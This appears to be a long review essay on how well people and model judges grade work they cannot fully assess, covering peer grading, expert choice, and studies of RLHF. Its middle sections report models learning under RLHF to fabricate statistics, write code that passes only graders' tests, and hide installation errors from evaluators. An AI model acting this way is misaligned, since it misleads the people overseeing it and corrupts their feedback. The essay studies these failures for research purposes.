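Large online courses have too many students for staff to grade every essay or design project, so students grade each other. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Wei and colleagues, 2013) studied a course on designing computer interfaces. Students practised on work that staff had already graded, then used a rubric to grade several classmates' projects and finally their own. In the second run of the course, 42.9% of the students' grades fell within 5 percentage points of the staff grade and 65.5% within 10. Students also graded their own work 7% higher than staff did, and work from their own country 3.6% higher than work from elsewhere.

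The researchers identified the rubric items that graders disagreed on most and reworded them to be more specific. This reduced the median error from 12.4% to 9.9%, a useful but modest improvement.

Older evidence from ordinary classrooms is similar. Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000), in *Student Peer Assessment in Higher Education*, combined 48 studies and found an average correlation of 0.69 between students' and teachers' marks. Agreement was better when students gave one overall judgement based on criteria they understood well than when they scored several separate dimensions. Students on advanced courses agreed with their teachers no more closely than beginners did, and using several student graders instead of one did not improve agreement.

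In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, Piech, Huang and colleagues (2013) analysed more than 63,000 peer grades from the same interface-design course and found that students who did well on an assignment tended to grade it more reliably. In one of their statistical models, they used a student's own grade to set how much weight to give the grades that student assigned. The finding agrees with the grammar study, but peer grading is a weak test of how well people judge work by the more skilled. Graders are on average as good as the students they grade, so most of them grade work near their own level.

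### Choosing between two experts

Sometimes a grader cannot assess the work at all and has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other on a question about which he has no opinion he trusts. The novice can't check most of their premises or tell how strongly those premises support their conclusions. Goldman argues that the novice can still have good grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other, without knowing what those reasons are. This contradicts another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind.

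A novice comparing two experts can watch how they argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are much weaker signs, since a well-coached witness can have both. Judging the replies still takes some skill, because a novice may mistake a confident change of subject for an answer.

The novice can also ask which side has a financial interest. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Or he can look at the experts' credentials and how many other experts agree with each of them.

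How much agreement is worth depends on how independent the other experts are. Suppose an expert endorses a claim H. By Bayes' rule, the novice should multiply his odds on H by

P(expert endorses H, if H is true) / P(expert endorses H, if H is false)

For an expert who is right 80% of the time, this ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so a novice who started at even odds should now be 80% confident. A second expert who is equally good and reached the same view independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94% confidence. But if the second expert only repeats what the first one says, he would have endorsed H whether or not it was true. His ratio is 1, so the novice should still be 80% confident. By this reasoning, followers who only repeat a guru's opinion add no evidence for it, however many of them there are.

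Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the view that more people hold is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions that depend on someone else's can still add evidence. For example, if followers are good at picking gurus, their choice of a particular guru is some evidence that he is right.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of all. A novice who can't judge an expert's present answer may still be able to check earlier ones, because a question can be hard at one time and easy later. This is his reply to the objection that relying on track records is circular. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether a repair worked. Once novices have verified a few experts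 in this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

These cues are mostly evidence about the producer rather than the work. A novice who accepts everything from an expert who is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time. But he will accept all of her correct answers (a true positive rate of 1) and catch none of her mistakes (a true negative rate of 0). Replies to objections are the exception, since they concern the particular claim in dispute.

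### Visible criteria and pooled graders

Either of two differences could explain why the surgical crowds did better than the grammar students. The crowds had a rubric that described visible movements, while the students had to know the rules of grammar to tell whether an answer was right. The researchers also averaged hundreds of ratings from the crowds, while the students worked alone. None of these studies varied the two differences separately.

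The logic puzzles suggest that the criterion matters more than pooling. Ten minutes of training made the worst students good at grading their own answers, without any pooling. Pooling the untrained students' grades would have made them less accurate, because each student marked only 35% of answers correctly. A majority vote of 17 such graders, each marking the same answer independently, would be right only about 10% of the time. When graders share a misconception, their agreement adds little, as with the guru's followers.

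Averaging the crowd's ratings of surgical video helped because individual errors were scattered around roughly the right score and so cancelled out. The ratings probably centered there largely because the rubric specified which movements to watch, although no comparison group rated the same video without a rubric. Averaging seems to have added little in the classroom studies, perhaps because students on the same course misunderstand the same things.

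A layperson with a good rubric can grade an expert when the layperson can see the difference between good and bad work. In the grammar study, only students who already knew the answers could see it. Averaging more of the low scorers' grades would have helped only where those students made different mistakes from one another.

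## Experiments on people grading AI output

Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so a grader often has to check the content closely to tell whether it is right. Researchers have measured how many errors people miss when they grade such text quickly, and what happens when a model is trained to win their approval.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They added hidden instructions to write authoritatively and persuasively, cautiously and uncertainly, in complex technical language, or in words simple enough for a child. Crowdworkers then checked the responses for factual mistakes and other errors. They could look facts up online, but their pay rates imply that they typically spent under three minutes on each pair of responses.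 The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Style | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The crowdworkers caught at most about a fifth of the faulty responses written without a style instruction, 9% of the faulty assertive responses, and 57% of the faulty cautious ones. These upper limits assume that every response they flagged contained a mistake. Complex language hardly changed how many mistakes they reported.

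These estimates are rough. The 300 responses covered five styles, or about 60 each, so the 12.5% for cautious responses represents only about six faulty ones. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, so the mistakes the crowdworkers judged differed between styles, as well as the wording.

Lack of knowledge can't explain all the missed errors. Anyone can spot needless repetition by reading closely, but the crowdworkers found it in 1.2% of the assertive responses, while the researchers found it in 10.5%.

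A bad first impression can also make graders see errors that aren't there. In another experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers graded some responses that had been written for a different request. They marked these responses as less factual, though an accurate recipe is still accurate when it is offered as a product description. When a separate group scored responses for overall quality, factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals to answer did. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this doesn't show which influenced the other.

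### Training a model to win approval

If people prefer confident answers, training a model on their preferences may make it more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this by having people grade outputs from models before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Graders had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the gold labels.

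In the programming task, graders had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The gold label was whether the program passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The 35 graders in the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The 10 in the programming task were students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues had dropped people who did badly or cheated in practice rounds, so the graders were probably better than typical paid annotators.

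For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions of the language model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, so the second reflected more general preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, graders had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests.

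| Task and reward | Grading errors before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Graders approved more outputs after RLHF even though the models had become barely more accurate. In the first reading experiment, the true negative rate fell from 59% to about 35%. The overall error rate rose above 50%, which is worse than chance, partly because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" answers as rejections. Those answers were therefore errors whenever the output was right.

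The capability gap had barely changed, so it can't explain why the graders got worse. They also didn't put in less effort. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of graders in the first reading experiment, 76% in the second and 90% in the programming one, so the result didn't come from a few easily misled people.

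The graders also became more confident in some of their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence. In the programming task, most of the increase in accepted wrong answers was at 75% confidence, perhaps because the graders knew how easily bugs in a program go unnoticed. The confidence figures aren't true probabilities, since the payment scheme deliberately discouraged people from answering "unsure".

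Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss because they contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and their logical mistakes were harder to notice. They also used better-chosen quotations and more convincing fabrications. One grader accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

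The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so graders relied more on their own tests. In one case, graders could easily find the bug in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, but it passed every test the graders wrote.

The training reward seems to explain much of this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers or programs, accuracy improved and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

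### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. In the reading task, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. A model trained this way gains little from trying to be accurate and has to make up any evidence it cites.

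When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the original set-up and the Chatbot Arena reward, the model learned to choose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. They then gave both the model and the reward model full passages, switched to a newer language model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the newer model or the reasoning step may also have mattered.

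Wen and colleagues replied to the criticism in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. But their graders did have the passage, and the original paper had not mentioned either restriction. The reading experiments are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does.

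The study's results are better evidence about graders, because people accepted more of the wrong answers after the model was trained, however unusual that training was. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with people, so we don't know how well people would catch the remaining errors of the model that reached 72%. Those errors might still be unusually convincing.

The criticism weakens the programming experiment less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward offers a simpler explanation, since a model that only has to pass the easiest tests will often write programs that pass the easy tests graders think of.

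The critics also accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had argued that training on users' approval rewards a model for manipulating people who are vulnerable to it. This is a form of overoptimisation, in which training raises the score on an imperfect measure of quality while true quality falls.

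### Seeing only part of the work

A grader with three minutes for a long passage sees only part of what he needs to judge the answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically. In their account, an AI assistant carries out a task and the grader sees only a partial record of what it did. From the record, he forms a belief about what probably happened and works out how good the result is on average under that belief. This is the apparent value. When he compares two records, A and B, he prefers A with probability

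1 / (1 + exp(−β × (apparent value of A − apparent value of B)))

where β is a positive number that measures how reliably he picks the record that looks better. RLHF then trains the assistant to maximise apparent value.

For any piece of work, the grader's overestimate is the apparent value minus the true value, or zero if that is negative. His underestimate is the reverse. Lang and colleagues define two distortions by comparing the trained assistant with one that behaves in the truly best way:

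- **Deceptive inflation** means that the grader overestimates the assistant more on average, and its work looks better to him.
- **Overjustification** means that the grader underestimates the assistant less on average, but its work is truly worse.

They prove that at least one of these must occur if the behaviour that looks best to the grader isn't truly best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best to him. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what appears in the record.

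One of their examples is an assistant that installs software. It can skip a difficult package, try to install it and leave any error messages in the log, or try to install it and hide the errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation works half the time and is worth 6 when it does. Skipping the package is worth 0. A failure with an error message is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user has to track it down.

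The grader sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention the package, he thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant skipped the installation. He therefore values such a log at 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 0, or −1.5.

| What the assistant does | True value on average | Apparent value on average |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −1.5 |
| Tries, and shows errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
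| Tries, and hides errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 2.25 |

Showing errors is best, but training on this grader's choices would teach the assistant to hide them, a behavior called deceptive inflation. The incentive to hide errors would disappear only if the grader believed that more than five in six silent logs concealed a failure.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite distortion. Suppose another package always installs correctly, but the normal log shows nothing when it does. The result is worth 6, or 5 if the assistant adds a long log that the user doesn't want to read. A grader who suspects half the time that the assistant skipped the job will value the result at only 3 when the log shows nothing. The assistant therefore learns to add the long log, which reassures the grader but lowers the true value by 1 point. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student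 who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

In their simulations, the assistant began or stopped hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted. They also gave the training algorithm the simulated grader's beliefs. In three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, the assistant then learned the truly best behaviour, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. This method can't recover some information. For example, if a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, the algorithm can't infer from the grader's choices how much he would mind the suppression.

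Real people don't calculate average values like this, and the theorem doesn't give the size of either distortion. But it shows that graders who reason sensibly from what they see can still give scores that mislead training. If the record they see leaves out the failure, access to the full record would help them much more than better reasoning.

### Expertise and time

Expertise should help graders, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the time and care experts take. Hosking and colleagues found almost five times as many factual errors as crowdworkers did in responses with no style instruction. They called their own annotations "expert", but the tasks were everyday ones, and their main advantage may have been that they looked more carefully. They were also testing their own hypothesis, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

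The crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well, scoring 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. A group can therefore agree well while overlooking most mistakes.

The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant skills and more time, but they had a similar problem. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the results of the full set of official tests. The verdicts correlated more strongly, at 0.59, with whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The programmers probably agreed partly because they took the same shortcut.

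Other studies find that people rely on appearance when checking is hard work. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated several models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Both the evaluators and the analysts who studied their evaluations reported an overwhelming mental workload, which may have affected the results.

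Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit for a task, so they could show that RLHF made people's verdicts worse under time pressure, but not how much of the error came from the pressure itself. Time pressure probably caused a large part of the error in the reading task, where graders misjudged more than 40% of answers even before RLHF, while groups without a time limit had been able to settle the same questions. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare graders of different ability.

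An expert with several days, full records and good testing tools might catch most of the errors these graders missed. Critiques from another model might also help. But extra time helps most when the grader could eventually work out the answer, as people could in the reading task. Even a week may not help a crowdworker judge a proof they can't follow.

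## Tests of model judges on questions they cannot answer

A judge model avoids some of the pressures that make people miss errors, such as fatigue and time pressure, but it may not know enough to grade the work. To find out how much this matters, researchers have asked a model to answer a set of questions and to grade other models' answers to the same questions. They then compared its verdicts on the questions it had got right with those on the questions it had got wrong.

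### Finance questions with and without a reference answer

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, at about an hour per question. One question asks how a two-year lease on telephones affects Abigail's accounts for 2023. She pays $3,000 on 1 April 2023 and $9,000 in each of the next two years. The accounting standard allows a simple treatment for short or low-value leases, which here spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, so her expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge model that fails to apply this rule might accept $3,000, the amount she paid that year.

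The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, and the same professionals graded the finance questions. The graders had the worked answers and could look things up, but not with a chatbot. They failed any response that contained a mistake. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

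Five of the six models then served as judges. They could reason before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it graded one response at a time. The first number in each cell is for questions the judge had answered correctly, and the second is for those it got wrong.

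| Judge model | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.16 | 0.52 / 0.13 | 0.59 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.02 | 0.67 / 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0.37 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.43 / 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with people on the questions it had itself got wrong, and Phi-4 did hardly better than chance. A human-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on those questions from 0.16 to 0.81. The margins of error are wide, at about 0.14 either way, but much smaller than the difference between the two figures.

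Some of the drop may come from kappa itself, which depends on the share of responses that are correct. Other models probably did worse on the questions GPT-4o got wrong. A grader that accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 60% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.50 when half the responses are correct, but only 0.32 when a fifth are. This can't be the main explanation, because GPT-4o graded the same questions well once it had a reference. Krumdick and colleagues also ran a pairwise test in which one response was always correct and the other wrong, so the share of correct responses was always half. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa still fell from 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly to 0.30 on the others. With a human-written reference, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.83.

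A weak judge with a good reference can beat a strong judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with GPT-4o's 68%. But Qwen graded more accurately with human-written references than GPT-4o did without them.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's expert-verified answer, and 0.69 with a human-written reference. When the researchers edited the human-written references to contain a mistake, the judges rejected many correct responses and kappa fell to 0.21, lower than with no reference.

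Such mistakes also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. When judges accepted a response that contradicted the reference, they had sometimes correctly identified the reference as wrong, but more often they had made a reasoning error, such as stating that the two agreed.

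The researchers also ran the pairwise test on five models that scored highly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. All five did worse than the weakest judge that was given a human-written reference. Some reward models, and some judges without a reference, did about as well as simple formulas that count the words a response shares with the reference.

The pairs in this test were fairly easy because the two responses often differed greatly in quality. *JudgeBench* (Tan et al., 2025) also paired correct and wrong responses to questions with known answers, but took both from the same model, so judges could rely less on writing style. GPT-4o chose the correct response only slightly more often than chance.

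### Harder problems and stronger producers

Questions that one model gets wrong also tend to be hard for others, so Krumdick and colleagues' comparison can't fully separate the effect of the judge not knowing the answer from the effect of the question being hard. It also doesn't show whether a stronger producer's mistakes are harder to catch.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined problem difficulty, the producer and the judge separately. The researchers used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both producer and judge, on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks of maths, knowledge and reasoning. Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers measured a model's ability by how often it was right, and a problem's difficulty by how often the models as a group were right. Without seeing a reference answer, the judges then graded a sample of these attempts,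 half of them correct where possible.

As problems became harder, judges rejected more correct answers (their true positive rate fell), but they did not consistently miss more errors (their true negative rate showed no clear trend). To explain the rejections of correct answers, Zhou and colleagues examined the reasoning that judges wrote before them and checked how often it contained a mistake in solving the problem. A judge that makes such a mistake may reject a correct answer because it differs from the judge's own, as the grader does in Dorner and colleagues' proof.

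The producer's ability mainly affected the true negative rate. Judges caught a much smaller share of the mistakes made by stronger producers, and accepted only a slightly larger share of those producers' correct answers. Stronger producers' mistakes seem to be harder to spot even on equally difficult problems. These producers probably make a larger share of their mistakes on hard problems, but that can't explain the lower true negative rate if that rate doesn't depend on difficulty.

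Errors in the answer keys may explain part of the result. If 2% of the keys are wrong and a producer is right half the time, only about 2% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. If the producer is right 95% of the time, that share rises to about 28%. A judge that accepts those answers is right, but the researchers would count it as having missed an error. The models in this study were probably less than 95% accurate on such a varied set of problems, so I expect the effect to be smaller here, but it grows as producers improve.

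When developers use a judge to filter a producer's answers, hard-to-spot mistakes can cancel out a stronger producer's advantage. If a producer's true score is b, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

bp / (bp + (1 − b)(1 − q))

Filtering answers with a judge can erase a stronger producer's lead in accuracy if the judge misses a larger share of that producer's mistakes. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers from each of two producers. One producer is right 50% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of its mistakes. The other is right 70% of the time, but the judge catches only half of its mistakes. After filtering, 82% of the weaker producer's accepted answers are correct, compared with 81% of the stronger one's. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with two versions of Gemma 2. Filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o removed 75.7% of the difference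 in accuracy between the 9-billion-parameter version and the 27-billion one.

The judge's own problem-solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where judging accuracy rose steadily with it. On easy problems, weak problem-solvers judged about as well as strong ones. On hard problems, greater ability did not reliably improve judging. When problems were very hard or the model producing the answers was strong, filtering with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did little to improve accuracy, so the difference between them was small. Replacing a judge with a somewhat stronger one may therefore help least on the work that is hardest to grade.

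### Answering before judging

*Do Before You Judge* found only a weak correlation between how well models answer questions and how well they judge answers, across 11 models and 21 tasks, even though both abilities draw on the same knowledge. The paper's main explanation is that the response being judged can sway a model's verdict. GPT-4 was swayed this way when it misgraded the elementary maths question it could solve by itself.

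This doesn't necessarily contradict Krumdick and colleagues. Their judges did much better, on average, on questions they could answer, but a judge can still misgrade many responses to such questions. A varied set of tasks may also include many that are easy or very hard, and Zhou and colleagues found that the judge's ability mattered less on those.

*Do Before You Judge* tries to make judges less easily swayed by having the model answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. This strengthened the link between answering and judging, which helps a developer choose a judge because the model that answers best is then more likely to judge best. But a model that answers wrongly is also more likely to judge wrongly.

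In Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise test, giving five judges their own answers as references raised kappa for all of them on questions they had answered correctly. GPT-4o's rose from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions the judges had got wrong, kappa fell for four of them, including GPT-4o, which dropped from 0.30 to 0.16, and stayed the same for the fifth. Some of the other judges' changes are within the margin of error, and the pattern is less clear when judges grade one response at a time. Still, having a judge answer first seems to be a poor remedy when it doesn't know the answer.

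A judge's reliability may also depend on whether it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. *Can LLMs Really Judge?* (2026) gave models only the best-supported argument for each possible answer. The models tended to fall for plausible misinformation on knowledge questions, but they showed some ability, though fragile, to tell good arguments from bad ones on reasoning questions. This may be because a faulty inference is visible in the argument itself, while a false fact can look just like a true one.

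### When all the facts are on the page

Missing knowledge may not be the only reason model judges make mistakes. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) had two models answer questions about a passage and then judge their own answers with the passage still available. On three of four sets of questions, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

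This is a worse result than it may appear. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and then accepts all its own answers will be right in 80% of its verdicts. So if judging accuracy means the share of verdicts that are right, a model whose judging accuracy is lower than its answering accuracy would have done better by accepting everything. *The Future of Facts* allows for this when it measures judges. If only 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, a judge has to be more than 90% accurate before it counts as useful. (A less accurate judge could still be worth having if missed errors cost much more than false alarms.)

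Bandyopadhyay also examined attention, the weights a language model gives to different parts of its input. The models gave the passage three to five times less attention when judging than when answering, and gave very little to the answer they were judging. This suggests that they made little use of the passage when judging, though attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses.

Further training didn't solve the problem. Training on answering made the models accept too many answers, and training on judging made them worse at answering. The study tested only two models, each grading its own answers. A model may repeat the misreading that led to its wrong answer when it grades that answer, so it might judge someone else's answers better.

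### Recognising facts a model cannot recall

Models can also judge answers they could not have produced. For *The Future of Facts*, researchers invented 150 facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight small open models on ten rewordings of each fact. At intervals, they asked a model what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali does, and whether some other substance does.

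All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. At one stage, a model could tell the right answer from a wrong one much more often than chance but almost never produced it unprompted. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

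The researchers found the same order in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 when they asked about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write about some of these facts more than others. The models could neither produce nor recognise the most obscure answers. They could recognise but not produce better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known. Recent events tended to be better known than old ones, but the models never fully learned to produce the lottery numbers for any year.

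A judge that can't answer a factual question may still be able to grade answers to it. How well it recognises the right answer depends on how plausible the wrong one is. Any model will reject "banana" as the capital of France more easily than "London", and a capable producer's mistakes are more likely to resemble "London". The experiments compare a model with itself, so they don't measure how well it would catch a stronger model's mistakes.

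The same study found that when researchers retrained the models with a new answer in place of an old one, the models began to give the new answer but accepted both when asked to judge. The new training text included no statement that the old answer was wrong, and real-world text often doesn't either. After a tax rate changes, a judge might therefore correctly identify the old rate as last year's, yet pass an essay that treats it as current.

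### Reading a verdict from a model's internal states

A model may also hold information about an answer's quality that it doesn't use in its written verdict. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B wrote answers to maths and science questions, and DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logic, factual accuracy and fluency.

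The researchers gave the small models the same answers and recorded the numbers that each model computed internally as it read, rather than asking for a score. They then trained simple classifiers to predict DeepSeek-V3's score from those numbers, typically using fewer than 100 examples of each score.

The classifiers separated high scores from low ones with an F1 of roughly 80–90%. (F1 combines the share of a class's items that a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right.) Predicting the exact score was harder, at about 50–60%. On most tasks, this was more than 20 points better than asking the small models for a score. The larger of two small models was not always better, whichever method the researchers used.

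They also had the classifiers built on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, rate each answer as good or bad on the five qualities, and used the totals to choose training examples for another model, Llama-2-7B. Training on these examples worked about as well as training on examples chosen by DeepSeek-V3, and both worked better than training on randomly chosen examples.

Li and colleagues conclude that judging requires much less capacity than producing. The classifiers' scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the classifiers learned to predict DeepSeek-V3's judgments, which may be wrong. If DeepSeek-V3 overrates well-presented mistakes, a classifier that copies it perfectly will too. Predicting a fluency score may also be easier than telling whether a proof is valid. The method can replace a large judge with a small one, but it still needs trustworthy scores for training. With expert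 labels, it could better test whether small models contain more knowledge than their verdicts show.

### Newer judges and work without an answer key

Most of these judges are old by late-2026 standards. Krumdick and colleagues used models from 2024 because every new producer requires another round of expert grading, and they preferred a varied set of models to a recent one. Current models can presumably answer many of the finance questions that GPT-4o got wrong, so they would probably grade answers to those questions better. The 0.16 figure describes GPT-4o and isn't a good estimate for a current judge.

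The general pattern seems more likely to hold for newer judges. They will still face questions they can't answer, though harder ones, and the finding that judges need a reference for such questions doesn't depend on which questions those are. Zhou and colleagues report that difficulty also affected the true positive rate in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Longer reasoning helped those judges and changed the results for the true negative rate, so it is less certain how quickly today's judges get worse at catching mistakes as the producer improves.

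Most of these tests also use questions with short, known answers. Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the key, even if the reasoning was bad. That rule is reasonable for arithmetic but not for a full mathematical proof, where the conclusion is given in advance and only the reasoning can be graded. A judge that does well by working out the final answer and comparing couldn't use that method on a proof. *Hard2Verify* is closer to a test of proof grading because its models had to judge individual steps. But a judge can get most steps right and still miss the one bad step that makes a proof invalid. A judge that catches 90% of bad steps will accept a tenth of the proofs that contain exactly one, however many good steps it also recognises.

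Open-ended work is even further from what these tests cover. Krumdick and colleagues excluded MT-Bench tasks such as writing a travel blog about Hawaii, along with responses on which their graders couldn't agree. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears public-procurement appeals. They scored 70 to 74 on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model graded the exam work, its marks differed substantially from those of the examining committee, which included experienced board members and judges. This is only one exam, but nobody can write a complete answer key in advance for this kind of work.

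## Measured biases of model judges and their effect on strong work

Some of a judge model's mistakes are systematic. It may favour its own answers, long answers or answers in a familiar style, which can raise or lower a producer's score regardless of the quality of the work. These biases are hard to measure because the answers a judge favours are often better. A strong model that prefers its own answer may be right, and a long answer may contain more of what the reader needs.

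### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own or similar models' outputs higher than they deserve. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated deserved from undeserved preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* using tasks with known answers: maths problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programs. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

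When the strongest judges chose their own answers, they were usually right. On the maths problems, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But in the rare cases where its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. More accurate models tended to favour their own answers more often when those answers were wrong, though they were wrong less often. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this bias.

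A judge may prefer its own wrong answer for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. If it can't solve a problem, any plausible wrong answer may convince it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the better answer it competed against. They measured

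self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses the other model's wrong answer)

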